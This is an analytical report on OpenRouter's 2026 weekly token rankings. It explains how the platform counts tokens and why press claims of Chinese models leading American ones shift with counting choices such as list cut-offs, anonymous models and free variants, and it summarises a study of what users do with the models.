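# Chinese AI models at the top of OpenRouter's token rankings in 2026

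## What OpenRouter is and what its ranking counts

OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to several hundred AI models and publishes a ranking of them by the number of tokens (units of text, often parts of words) they process. In the week from 30 March to 5 April 2026, the top six models all came from Chinese companies. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily calculated that Chinese models in the ranking processed 12.96 trillion tokens that week and American ones 3.03 trillion, the fifth week in a row that China led. The lead disappeared in mid-April but returned at the end of the month, and by 29 November the renewed lead had lasted 31 weeks.

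### What happens to a request

OpenRouter lets programmers use models from different companies through one account and one interface, so they don't need a separate account and separate code for each company. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user deposits money and then sends requests, each of which names a model and includes some text. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs the model. The reply comes back with a count of the tokens processed, and OpenRouter uses the listed price to calculate the cost and deducts it from the deposit.

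A model's developer, which OpenRouter calls its "author", is the company that made it, and its host is the company whose servers run it. These can be different companies. For example, OpenRouter lists Anthropic, Google and Amazon as hosts of Claude Opus 5, which was developed by the American company Anthropic. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can have many more hosts. When a model has several hosts, the user can ask for the cheapest or the fastest, and if one host returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next.

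OpenRouter adds nothing to the hosts' prices and makes its money by charging a fee on deposits. The fee is 5.5% of an ordinary payment, with a minimum of 80 cents, and 5% of a cryptocurrency payment, according to OpenRouter's *Simplifying our platform fee*. OpenRouter still listed the 5.5% rate in December 2025. Some models also have a free version, which a user can call 50 times a day, or 1,000 times a day after buying at least ten credits. The ranking counts tokens from free requests like any others.

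### Who uses it, and how much

OpenRouter (2026) says it started in early 2023 and has grown at least tenfold every year since. Outside evidence is consistent with that growth. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected the daily figures from OpenRouter's website and found that traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. The weekly total was 6.18 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 252 trillion in the week to 29 November 2026, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The two national totals in the April claim add up to about 16 trillion tokens, roughly a sixteenth of the November 2026 total.

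OpenRouter's user base has grown more slowly than its traffic. OpenRouter (2026) counted more than 8 million programmers in May, and by August the company reported more than 10 million programmers and companies as users. That month the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. The price was more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援*, 2026).

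OpenRouter's customers include large companies such as the chipmaker NVIDIA, the video-call company Zoom and Lovable, according to *OpenRouter to Sell to Stripe* (2026), a notice from OpenRouter's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Many people also use OpenRouter through third-party apps. Among the apps Fradkin could observe in April 2025, the coding assistants Cline and Roo Code used OpenRouter the most, and several of the others let people chat with fictional characters.

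### Tokens and agents

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Prompt tokens are those in the text a user sends, and completion tokens are those the model produces. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens are included in the completion tokens.

A simple question to a chatbot takes one call to the model. An agent is a program that calls a model many times to carry out a task, for instance by reading files, changing them and running tests. The model usually keeps nothing in memory between calls, so each time the agent has to resend the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the contents of any files it has opened.

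In a hypothetical example, an agent has to fix a software bug. Its first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. The model answers with 500 tokens, asking to see another file. The agent fetches the 4,500-token file and makes a second call containing the original 10,000 tokens, the model's answer and the new file, or 15,000 tokens in all. Each later call is 5,000 tokens longer than the one before, for the same reason.

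| Call | Prompt tokens | Part of the prompt already sent in the call before | Completion tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 500 | 46,500 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 330,000 |

After ten calls, the task has used 330,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 5,000. Without the repeated text, the total would be only 55,500, so resending has made it about six times larger. This multiple grows with the number of calls. If the first prompt has *c* tokens and each call adds *g*, then *n* calls use *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 prompt tokens, and the second term grows roughly with the square of *n*. Twenty calls in the example would use 1.16 million tokens, about three and a half times as many as ten calls.

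Real traffic also consists mostly of prompts. In Fradkin's data from early 2025, prompt tokens outnumbered completion tokens by about 13 to 1. Agents have since become far more common on OpenRouter, which classifies customers' API keys as human, mixed or agentic. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), agentic keys' share of all tokens rose from 8% in October 2025 to 76% a year later. Some of the growth in token volume may therefore come from longer automated runs, which can raise the total without adding users.

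### The counting rules

OpenRouter gives its counting rules at the bottom of its *LLM Rankings* page. A model's token volume is the sum of its prompt and completion tokens. OpenRouter groups tokens by UTC day, which runs from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Beijing. "This Week" means the last seven complete days, so on a Monday it covers the previous Monday through Sunday, the same week that Chinese newspapers report.

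OpenRouter ranks variants of the same model separately, including free versions. In early September 2026, the free variant of MiniMax M3 ranked sixth. OpenRouter also ranks successive releases separately, which can change which model comes first. That week, two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fourth and fifth, with 12.4 and 5.19 trillion tokens. Combined, they would have ranked above the leader, Tencent's Hy4 preview, which had 14.7 trillion.

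OpenRouter's ranking excludes requests that a user or app keeps private. According to OpenRouter's *Data API* documentation, it also excludes traffic under "zero data retention", a setting under which the host does not routinely store prompts or replies. Companies with confidential data probably choose that setting more often than hobbyists do. If so, the ranking understates their usage by an amount that can't be calculated from the public figures.

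The chart names ten models and groups the rest as "Others". The national totals in the press cover only the named models, nine in some articles and ten in others. In the week to 29 November, the ten named models accounted for about 184 of the 252 trillion tokens in Liu's (刘's) figures, so the national comparison left out more than a quarter of the traffic. The downloadable data allow a fuller count because they list the top 50 models for every day since 1 January 2025.

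### Cached tokens and different tokenizers

Many hosts cache the processed form of a recent prompt so that they don't have to process the same text from scratch when it is resent, and they charge much less for the part they can reuse. *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*, by 宋 (2026) in National Business Daily, reports that Tencent's Hy4 flash costs 0.5 yuan per million prompt tokens, or 0.02 yuan if they are cached. In the invented repair task, up to 270,000 of the 325,000 prompt tokens could come from the cache. The task would add 330,000 tokens to the ranking if OpenRouter counts cached tokens, and as few as 60,000 if it does not.

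OpenRouter does not state in its ranking rules whether cached and reasoning tokens count in full, but they most likely do. The ranking adds up prompt and completion tokens. In *Usage Accounting*, OpenRouter's documentation for single requests, the same terms are used, with cached tokens included in prompt tokens and reasoning tokens in completion tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and its investor a16z, also treats reasoning tokens as completion tokens.

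The ranking may undercount tokens for Anthropic's models, though. OpenAI and Google include cached tokens when they report the size of a prompt, while Anthropic reports them separately, according to skills.sh's *LLM Provider Usage Statistics*, a reference sheet for programmers. OpenRouter says the Anthropic counts in its data are the ones Anthropic reports. If OpenRouter does not add the cached tokens back, a Claude model would be credited with 60,000 tokens or fewer for the repair task, while a competitor doing the same work would be credited with 330,000. The layout of OpenRouter's usage reports implies that it does add them back, but the documentation does not confirm this for the ranking.

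Even without caching, the amount of text in a token varies. OpenRouter takes each count from the host's own tokenizer, and one tokenizer may split a sentence into 20 tokens where another produces 25. The company therefore warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable, and that its downloadable row for all remaining models, which mixes many tokenizers, gives only a "coarse magnitude". National totals also mix tokenizers. This could hardly explain a lead of four to one or more, but it makes the decimals in those totals unreliable.

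### What OpenRouter does not claim for the ranking

OpenRouter lists several limits of its ranking. The figures measure adoption, not quality. They cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, so they leave out the rest of the market, including traffic on developers' own services. They also count tokens, not requests, users or money spent. Some models write longer responses than others, so a higher total does not by itself mean that people prefer a model for a given task.

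Researchers disagree about how closely OpenRouter's traffic resembles AI use in general. Aubakirova and colleagues call it representative of how people use language models, citing OpenRouter's scale and the fact that more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University with no stated tie to the company, calls it unrepresentative because people who use ChatGPT directly do not appear in the data, the popular coding tool Cursor did not (at least publicly) send its traffic through OpenRouter, and programming and character chat made up a disproportionate share of the remaining traffic. Fradkin's argument is more specific and more convincing. Scale alone cannot make up for the absence of the largest consumer products, and OpenRouter's current statement on the ranking page is closer to Fradkin's position than to the one its own staff took in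 2025.

### "Call volume" and "Chinese models"

Chinese reports usually call these figures 调用量, which Yicai's English edition translates literally as "call volume". Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* puts the figure for the week to 22 November at 210 trillion tokens. "Call volume" here counts tokens rather than calls, so the repair task above, which makes ten calls, adds 330,000 tokens to it. The reports also tend to describe OpenRouter's total as the global total. National Business Daily gives the 252 trillion tokens of late November as the call volume of AI models worldwide, but Liu cautions that the data leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps.

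A "Chinese model" is one with a Chinese developer, and Aubakirova and colleagues include organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The label does not depend on who hosts the model or which country the user is in. When a user in Ohio sends a request to an open-weight DeepSeek model on an American company's servers, the tokens count as Chinese, even though the text does not have to leave the United States and the payment goes to the American host.

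Assigning a developer to a country sometimes takes judgement. *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (未来科技界, 2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, counts companies based in both the United States and France as American. OpenRouter also offers some anonymous models under code names before their developers come forward, and there may be no evidence of where those developers are based. In August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha reached 11.6 trillion tokens within three days of its release and tied for first place that week. Observers guessed that its developer was Chinese, but nobody had confirmed this, so the column left the model out of both the Chinese and American totals.

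## The weekly totals for Chinese and American models

### The week of 30 March to 5 April 2026

OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens in the week of 30 March to 5 April, 18.9% more than in the week before. Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion, up 31.5%, and American models for 3.03 trillion, up less than 1%. These figures appear in *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), an article from the newspaper Global Times that China's trade promotion council (CCPIT) republished. The article cites National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) for the finding that China had led for five weeks.

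National Business Daily calculates the national totals itself from the models named in OpenRouter's chart, usually nine. OpenRouter's ranking page does not give national totals. Some English reports nevertheless attribute them to OpenRouter, including gmt8press (2026), which describes the April figures as OpenRouter's own calculation, and the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, which presents a later week's totals as OpenRouter data. Both mention that the totals cover "listed" models, but neither says how much traffic the list leaves out.

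The free version of Qwen3.6 Plus, from the e-commerce company Alibaba, led the six Chinese models at the top of the ranking with 4.6 trillion tokens, and Qwen3.6 Plus Preview came third with 1.64 trillion. Alibaba had released Qwen3.6 Plus only on the Thursday, and it reached the top of the weekly ranking in four days. On the Saturday it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a record for a single day on OpenRouter.

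The other Chinese models on the list processed a total of 6.72 trillion tokens. They probably included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were on the list two weeks earlier and two weeks later. American models held at most the last three of the nine places but still totaled 3.03 trillion tokens, so each of the top six models must have processed at least a trillion. Without the two Qwen models, Chinese models would have led by 2.2 to 1 instead of 4.3 to 1.

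### When China led and when it did not

A few months earlier, in the week of 24 November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, according to Yicai Global. A week later there were none, and three American developers (xAI, Anthropic and Google) held all nine places, as 刘 notes.

The table gives National Business Daily's totals for selected weeks since then, in trillions of tokens. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the percentage changes in the following week's report. The last column is the share of OpenRouter's tokens that the newspaper counted for neither country, mostly because they went to models used too little to make the list.

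| Week (2026) | All tokens | Chinese | American | Ratio | In neither total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | – | 4.12 | 2.94 | 1.4 | – |
| 2–8 March | – | 4.19 | 3.63* | 1.2 | – |
| 9–15 March | 16.9* | 4.69 | 3.29 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.36 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 23–29 March | 22.7* | 9.86* | 3.01* | 3.3 | 43% |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 4.3 | 41% |
| 6–12 April | – | 5.83* | 4.07* | 1.4 | – |
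| 13–19 April | 20.6 | 4.44 | 4.91 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 | 4.4 | 52% |
| 13–19 July | 62.2* | 36.1* | 7.28* | 5.0 | 30% |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | 14.1 | 39% |
| 21–27 September | – | 62.22 | 14.2 | 4.4 | – |
| 28 September–4 October | 166* | 57.5* | 16.2* | 3.5 | 56% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 | 38% |
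| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 13.94 | 11.9 | 29% |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 131.44 | 21.26 | 6.2 | 35% |

China's first lead, in February, was short. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜*, counted 9–15 March as the second week in a row with China ahead, so a new run had begun on 2 March. The newspaper reported in its headline for the week of 2 March that China had overtaken the United States "again", after its total rose 34.9%. The Chinese total for 23 February to 1 March was therefore about 3.1 trillion tokens, and the American total must have been at least as high.

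Chinese volume then rose every week until 5 April. It fell by more than half the following week, but the percentages in Coinlive's report imply that Chinese models still led, by 5.83 trillion tokens to 4.07 trillion. Their lead from 2 March therefore lasted six weeks, one more than had passed when the April headlines appeared. American models took the lead in the week of 13–19 April, with 4.908 trillion tokens to 4.441 trillion.

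Chinese models regained the weekly lead over American models in the week of 27 April. This date follows from *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席* (宋, 2026), which counted 1–7 June as the sixth week in a row. The newest count, in *全球AI大模型周调用量回落6.75%，TOP 5中国占四席* (温, 2026), covers 30 November to 6 December and extends the run to 32 weeks. Chinese volume fell by 21% that week, and the ratio of Chinese to American volume dropped from 11.9 to 6.2.

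DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, released in October, accounts for much of the recent Chinese lead. It processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 100 trillion the week after and 85.9 trillion in the latest week. In late November it processed more tokens than the other eight models on the list combined. Without it, Chinese models would have led by 2.4 to 1, 4.7 to 1 and 2.1 to 1 in those three weeks.

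The lead was less concentrated in September. 陈 (2026), in *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*, wrote for the state-run site China.org.cn that no single Chinese model explained the gap, and the figures support this. The leading Chinese model accounted for 19.6 trillion of the 62.22 trillion Chinese tokens in the week of 21–27 September, and without it Chinese models would still have led by 3 to 1.

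### Tokens in neither total

In the April week, 11 trillion tokens were in neither national total. On the extreme assumption that all of them went to American models, the United States would have led by 14.04 trillion to 12.96 trillion. If they were split only between Chinese and American models, American models would have needed 95% of them to draw level.

A count by developer is a better test because it includes each company's less popular models. OpenRouter publishes weekly volumes for the largest developers, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) added them up for the four weeks before 14 April. Six Chinese developers had 39.9 trillion tokens, or 52% of the total. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had 28.0 trillion. Smaller developers had the remaining 8.4 trillion, and the Chinese developers would have led even if all of those had been American.

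China's lead was much smaller by this count than by the newspaper's. The last "week" in Codesota's data probably covered only a day or two, since Codesota's total of about 76 trillion tokens is too low for four full weeks. The closest comparison is therefore with the newspaper's totals for the three weeks from 23 March to 12 April.

| Count | Chinese | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed models, 23 March–12 April | 28.6 trillion | 10.1 trillion | 2.8 |
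| By developer, about the same period | 39.9 trillion | 28.0 trillion | 1.4 |

Counting by developer raises the Chinese total by about two-fifths and nearly triples the American one. American developers' traffic was evidently spread over more models, many of them used too little to make the list. Google, the clearest example, was the largest developer on OpenRouter in Codesota's four weeks, with 10.15 trillion tokens, but had no model in the top six in the April week.

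If the 11 trillion unlisted tokens in the April week were divided in roughly the same way, China led by about 16 trillion to 8 trillion. The headline correctly put China ahead, but a lead of two to one is more realistic than one of more than four to one. Xiaomi, which gave MiMo-V2-Pro away until 2 April, contributed 9.9 trillion tokens to Codesota's Chinese total. Without Xiaomi, the two countries would have been almost level, at 30.0 and 28.0 trillion.

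China's lead in early March is more doubtful, because the two totals for the week of 9–15 March differed by only 1.4 trillion tokens and left out more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) groups the ten largest developers by whether their models are open-weight or proprietary. The proprietary group had 60% of the tokens in March, but by mid-June the shares had reversed.

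Dirac doesn't group models by country, but the largest proprietary developers on OpenRouter are American and most of the large open-weight ones are Chinese. American developers were therefore probably still ahead in mid-March, when the newspaper reported China's second consecutive weekly lead. Dirac also leaves out MiMo-V2-Pro for the period when it was free, to avoid distorting the shares. The exclusion began only on 18 March, so it can't explain the whole difference.

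It is also uncertain which country led in the week of 6–12 April. Chinese models were ahead by 1.8 trillion tokens among listed models, but at least 10 trillion tokens went to unlisted ones. If American developers' share of those tokens was as large as in Codesota's figures, the two countries were about level.

In June the list left out even more tokens. In the first week, Chinese models had 14.19 trillion and American models 3.2 trillion, while 18.7 trillion were in neither total. 宋 also puts DeepSeek's total for that week at 6.75 trillion, more than Anthropic's or Google's, although its most popular model had only 3.69 trillion. So the list missed Chinese tokens too, but this doesn't settle which country had more. Dirac's figures for mid-June, when open-weight developers had 60% of about 6 trillion tokens a day, are stronger evidence that China was ahead.

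If the listed Chinese models have more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, China leads wherever the unlisted models come from. Their share was 48% in the April week, 39% in early June and 57% in late July. It fell to 35% in the week of 28 September, partly because the most-used model was anonymous and counted for neither country. It was just over 50% a week later, 66% in late November and 56% in the newest week.

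OpenRouter's chart of developers no longer allows the same check because it now counts text requests instead of tokens, according to OpenRouter's page from late October. The two countries are close by requests. In the week of 19 October, the five Chinese developers on the chart had 45.7% of requests and the three American ones had 44.1%. By the newest week, four American developers had 46.9% and four Chinese ones had 43.9%, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*.

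Chinese models led American models by six to one in tokens but nearly tied with them in requests, in part because requests to DeepSeek are unusually long. DeepSeek received 30.6% of the 8.16 billion requests that week, or about 2.5 billion. Its two listed models processed 99.2 trillion tokens, or nearly 40,000 per request. The average for all other developers was at most 24,000. The list of nine models also widens the gap in tokens because it leaves out most of the American models that received requests.

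### Nine models or ten

The number of models counted can change the ratio considerably. For the week of 23–29 November, 宋 added up the tokens for nine models and found a Chinese lead of 11.9 to 1. 刘 counted ten for Yicai and found a lead of 9.1 to 1. The Chinese total was 165.94 trillion tokens in both counts, but the American total was 13.94 trillion in 宋's and 18.27 trillion in 刘's.

The difference of 4.33 trillion tokens came from a single model, the free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American chipmaker Nvidia. It ranked tenth, 0.04 trillion behind the ninth-place model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which had 4.37 trillion. Leaving out Nemotron lowered the American total by almost a quarter.

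Such changes can also look like growth or decline. The newspaper's American total fell by 27% in that November week, partly because Nemotron had dropped off the list, while Yicai's fell by only 5%. Nemotron returned to ninth place the week after, and the newspaper's American total rose by 53%, from 13.94 to 21.26 trillion. Nemotron's 4.63 trillion tokens made up more than half of the increase, but it had processed nearly as many the week before. Counting ten models in both weeks, the American total rose by 16%.

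| Week | Models counted | Chinese | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 November | 9 | 165.94 trillion | 13.94 trillion | 11.9 |
| 23–29 November | 10 | 165.94 trillion | 18.27 trillion | 9.1 |
| 30 November–6 December | 9 | 131.44 trillion | 21.26 trillion | 6.2 |
| 30 November–6 December | 10 | 135.43 trillion | 21.26 trillion | 6.4 |

A longer list doesn't always favor American models. The tenth model in the latest week was Chinese, so including it raised the ratio slightly.

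Yicai's reports do not always count the same number of models. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, counted nine for the week to 22 November, and the following report counted ten. The Chinese total for the week to 22 November is 111.16 trillion tokens in the first report and 114.86 trillion in the second. OpenRouter's own chart also changed, from ten named models in early September to nine by late October, although the ranking below the chart still had ten.

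The cut-off also contributed a lot to the highest ratio in the series, 14.1 to 1 in the week of 20–26 July. 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), a financial website's reprint of the newspaper's report, gives an American total of 2.34 trillion tokens, down 68% in a week. Two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had been eighth and ninth the week before. Both dropped off the list, which left Nemotron 3 Ultra as the only American model.

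People may still have been using the two Claude models. The ninth-placed model that week had 1.76 trillion tokens, so each of them could have had almost as many and still missed the list. Including them could have raised the American total to as much as 5.9 trillion and lowered the ratio to as low as 5.6, compared with 5.0 the week before, when both were on the list.

These swings are large because the American total usually includes only two to four models, so losing one can halve it. The Chinese total includes more models and, since October, has had one with a very large token count at the top, so losing a model in ninth place makes little difference. The ratio therefore tends to jump when an American model crosses the cut-off, even if hardly anyone has changed models.

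### Anonymous models

Ox Alpha was not the only anonymous model missing from the national totals.

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March, described as an agent model with more than a trillion parameters. It processed 0.666 trillion tokens by the end of that Sunday and ranked seventh for the week. 宋 doesn't say how the newspaper counted it, but it can't have been part of the Chinese total, because the top three Chinese models accounted for 4.13 of those 4.69 trillion tokens, leaving only 0.56 trillion.

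The following week Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro went straight to first place. Wallstreetcn's *The usage of domestic models has surpassed that of American models* (2026) counts Xiaomi's test and official versions as one model in its top-nine ranking. The test version was almost certainly Hunter Alpha. Chinese usage reportedly grew 57% that week, from 4.69 to 7.36 trillion tokens. This overstates the growth, which was about 37% if Hunter Alpha is also counted as Chinese in the earlier week.

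Combining Xiaomi's two versions also seems to have changed the American total. Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, reports 3.536 trillion tokens for four American models in the combined top nine. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* gives 2.954 trillion for the same week, with the same Chinese total. The difference of 0.58 trillion is about the weekly usage of a model at the bottom of the list, so a fourth American model probably took the place of Xiaomi's second version. China's lead was 2.1 to 1 by Lv's count and 2.5 to 1 by the other.

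Space Bunny Alpha had a much larger effect. It appeared on Wednesday 23 September and reached third place by Sunday, with almost 14 trillion tokens. Independent tests led observers to suspect that MiniMax had made it, but 陈 reports that neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this. The official ratio of Chinese to American tokens that week, which excluded Space Bunny Alpha, was 4.4 to 1. Including it would have made the ratio about 5.4 to 1 if the model was Chinese and 2.2 to 1 if it was American.

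Space Bunny Alpha came first the week after. Its exact volume can't be worked out from the newspaper's totals, but it must have been higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 25.6 trillion tokens that week. 宋 (2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, places DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first in the week of 5–11 October, after a 60% rise to 41 trillion. By then Space Bunny Alpha had dropped off the list. The Chinese total rose by 51% that week, while OpenRouter's total traffic grew by less than 4%.

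| Week | Chinese total as reported | If Space Bunny Alpha was Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 21–27 September | 62.2 trillion | about 76 trillion |
| 28 September–4 October | 57.5 trillion | at least 83 trillion |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 trillion | at least 86.7 trillion |

If the suspicion about MiniMax is correct, Chinese usage did not drop in the middle week, and much of the October rise came from a change in what the newspaper could count. Most of the rest came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview, a new model from the Shanghai start-up StepFun that entered the list with 8.84 trillion tokens.

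OpenRouter still listed the developer of Space Bunny Alpha as "stealth" in late October. The model had processed 46.9 trillion tokens in the previous thirty days, the third-highest volume of any model on the platform.

### Free versions and successive releases

OpenRouter ranks variants of a model separately, which affects the national totals. If two variants make the list, their country's total includes the tokens of both, but they take up two of the nine places and may push out a model from the other country. If only one makes the list, the total omits the other's tokens.

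Tencent's Hy3 took two places in the week of 20–26 July because OpenRouter ranked its paid and free versions separately. The paid version came third, with 3.94 trillion tokens. The free version, which had led the ranking for two weeks in July before it left OpenRouter, still came ninth, with 1.76 trillion. If OpenRouter had ranked them together, Hy3 would have remained third and another model would have entered the list, possibly one of the two Claude models whose absence brought the ratio to 14.1.

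The same rule left out some of MiniMax M3.1 Flash's tokens. In late October its free version ranked fourth, with 12.6 trillion tokens, while its paid version had 1.47 trillion, too few to make the list. A count of the top nine would therefore have missed about a tenth of the model's traffic.

OpenRouter's ranking for that week gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. The Chinese models in the top nine had 93.5 trillion tokens and the American models had 22.7 trillion, a ratio of 4.1. Two releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first and second, and combining them would have moved GLM 5.3 into the top nine with 5.19 trillion tokens. Adding the paid version of M3.1 Flash as well would have brought the Chinese total to 100.2 trillion and the ratio to 4.4, a far smaller change than those caused by Nemotron and Space Bunny Alpha.

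## What request records show about users and tasks

OpenRouter's weekly totals don't show who uses a model or for what, but its records of individual requests show some of this. The fullest analysis of these records is a study by Aubakirova and colleagues for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which came out in December 2025 and as a preprint in January 2026. They examined more than 100 trillion tokens. Most of their results cover the 13 months to 30 November 2025, so their percentages describe the period before Chinese models first took the weekly lead.

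### How the study sorted requests

Each record contains the time of the request, the model and host that handled it, the token counts, the response time, and whether the model called a tool (an outside program such as a web search). The researchers never saw the text of prompts or replies. They studied what people were doing using labels that OpenRouter produces for about 0.25% of prompts and replies.

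OpenRouter passes up to the first 1,000 characters of a sampled prompt to a Google service that sorts text by subject. The service returns categories such as programming or role-playing games, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The study drops categories that score below 0.5 and merges the rest into broader groups. "Roleplay", for example, includes role-playing games, adult content and some creative dialogue. Most results leave out prompts that fit no group, so the task percentages describe only the traffic that could be grouped.

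OpenRouter labels prompts only from customers who agree to this in exchange for a discount. The sample therefore probably has too many price-conscious customers and too few companies with confidential data.

The 1,000-character limit is a particular problem for agents. In English, 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, while programming prompts often had more than 20,000. An agent's prompt usually begins with standing instructions, so the label may describe the agent rather than the user's task. If someone uses a coding agent to sort invoices, the request could count as programming.

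The researchers inferred a customer's region from the account's billing location because location data for individual requests was imprecise or anonymized. This method assigns a multinational company's requests to the region where the company is billed, and an app's traffic to the region where its owner is billed, even if most of the app's users live elsewhere.

Three of the five authors worked for OpenRouter, including its founder, Alex Atallah. The other two worked for a16z, and one of them, the lead author, designed and carried out the analysis. According to Contrary Research, Atallah became interested in language models in late 2022 by asking whether one company would win the whole market. The study concludes that no single model dominates and advises developers to combine several, which is the service OpenRouter sells. In a version for a16z's website, Aubakirova and colleagues describe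 the growth of agents as a "strategic opening" for founders, the people a16z invests in. The authors' interpretations sometimes go further than their data, but none of this is a reason to distrust the token counts.

### Chinese models at the end of 2025

Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024. Their share reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 and averaged 13.0% over the year, with most of the growth in the second half. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and proprietary models from outside China averaged 70%.

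The 13.0% average gives every week equal weight, although traffic was much heavier at the end of the year than at the beginning. Models from the five Chinese developers among the study's ten largest open-weight developers processed 23.3 trillion tokens. The study's total was somewhat above 100 trillion, so their share was below 23.3%. DeepSeek accounted for 14.37 trillion, more than the other four combined.

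The table shows what people used several groups of models for, as a share of each group's tokens in 2025.

| Models | Main uses |
|---|---|
| All open-weight models | Roleplay about 52%, programming 15–20% |
| Chinese open-weight models | Programming and technology 39%, roleplay about 33% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often more than two-thirds |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Programming 40–60% |
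| Claude (Anthropic) | Programming and technology more than 80% |

Chinese models had no typical use in 2025, because people used DeepSeek and Qwen very differently. They mostly chatted and wrote stories with DeepSeek, and used Qwen mainly for programming. Across Chinese models, programming and technology together had a 39% share, which was larger than roleplay's. Aubakirova and colleagues call this a majority, but it is less than half.

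Chinese models handled a minority of the traffic in both of the largest tasks, roleplay and programming. In roleplay, they had 8% of tokens in May 2025. By late in the year, proprietary models had 42% and open-weight models from outside China had 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese ones. These percentages contradict the chart's caption, which describes Chinese and other open-weight models as sharing the traffic about equally. In programming, proprietary models still handled most of the traffic. Chinese models handled most of the open-weight portion in mid-2025, then lost that lead to Western open-weight models in the fourth quarter.

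By the spring of 2026, two Chinese models, MiMo-V2-Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, accounted for about 49% of all coding tokens on OpenRouter, according to a digital agency's market report (Digital Applied, 2026). An agency blog is a weak source for this figure, but both models were also at or near the top of the weekly ranking in March and April. Both were free for part of that time.

### Where the customers were

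Aubakirova and colleagues do not report which regions the requests to Chinese models came from. Their regional figures cover all models together and measure spending, not tokens or requests. North America was the largest region but had less than half of spending for most of the period. Europe's share stayed between the mid-teens and the low twenties, and Asia's rose from about 13% to 31%. The paper later describes Asia's 31% as a share of token demand, but the chart measures spending.

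Chinese speakers writing in Chinese probably don't explain the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter. English accounted for 82.9% of all tokens on the platform and simplified Chinese for only 4.95%. Chinese models averaged 13% of tokens, so even if they had handled all the Chinese-language prompts, most of the text they processed would have been in other languages. These figures don't rule out programmers in China who write their prompts in English, and source code is mostly English wherever its author lives.

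### Longer prompts, programming and agents

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average completion grew from about 150 to 400. Almost all of the increase in prompt length came from programming, where a request can include large parts of a codebase. Prompts for other tasks stayed fairly short.

Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% in November. The 11% figure is doubtful because the study's consistent task labels begin only in May 2025. People asked for help with code less often than the November figure suggests, because programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. Half of the tokens would correspond to only a fifth to a quarter of the requests.

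The paper went further and described the typical request as one step in an agent's work. The evidence was indirect: requests had become longer, models called tools more often, and more than half of tokens went through models that reason before answering. OpenRouter's later classification of API keys doesn't support the claim for 2025, since agentic keys accounted for only 8% of tokens that October. "Mixed" keys may also have included some agents, but they would have had to include a great many for the claim to hold.

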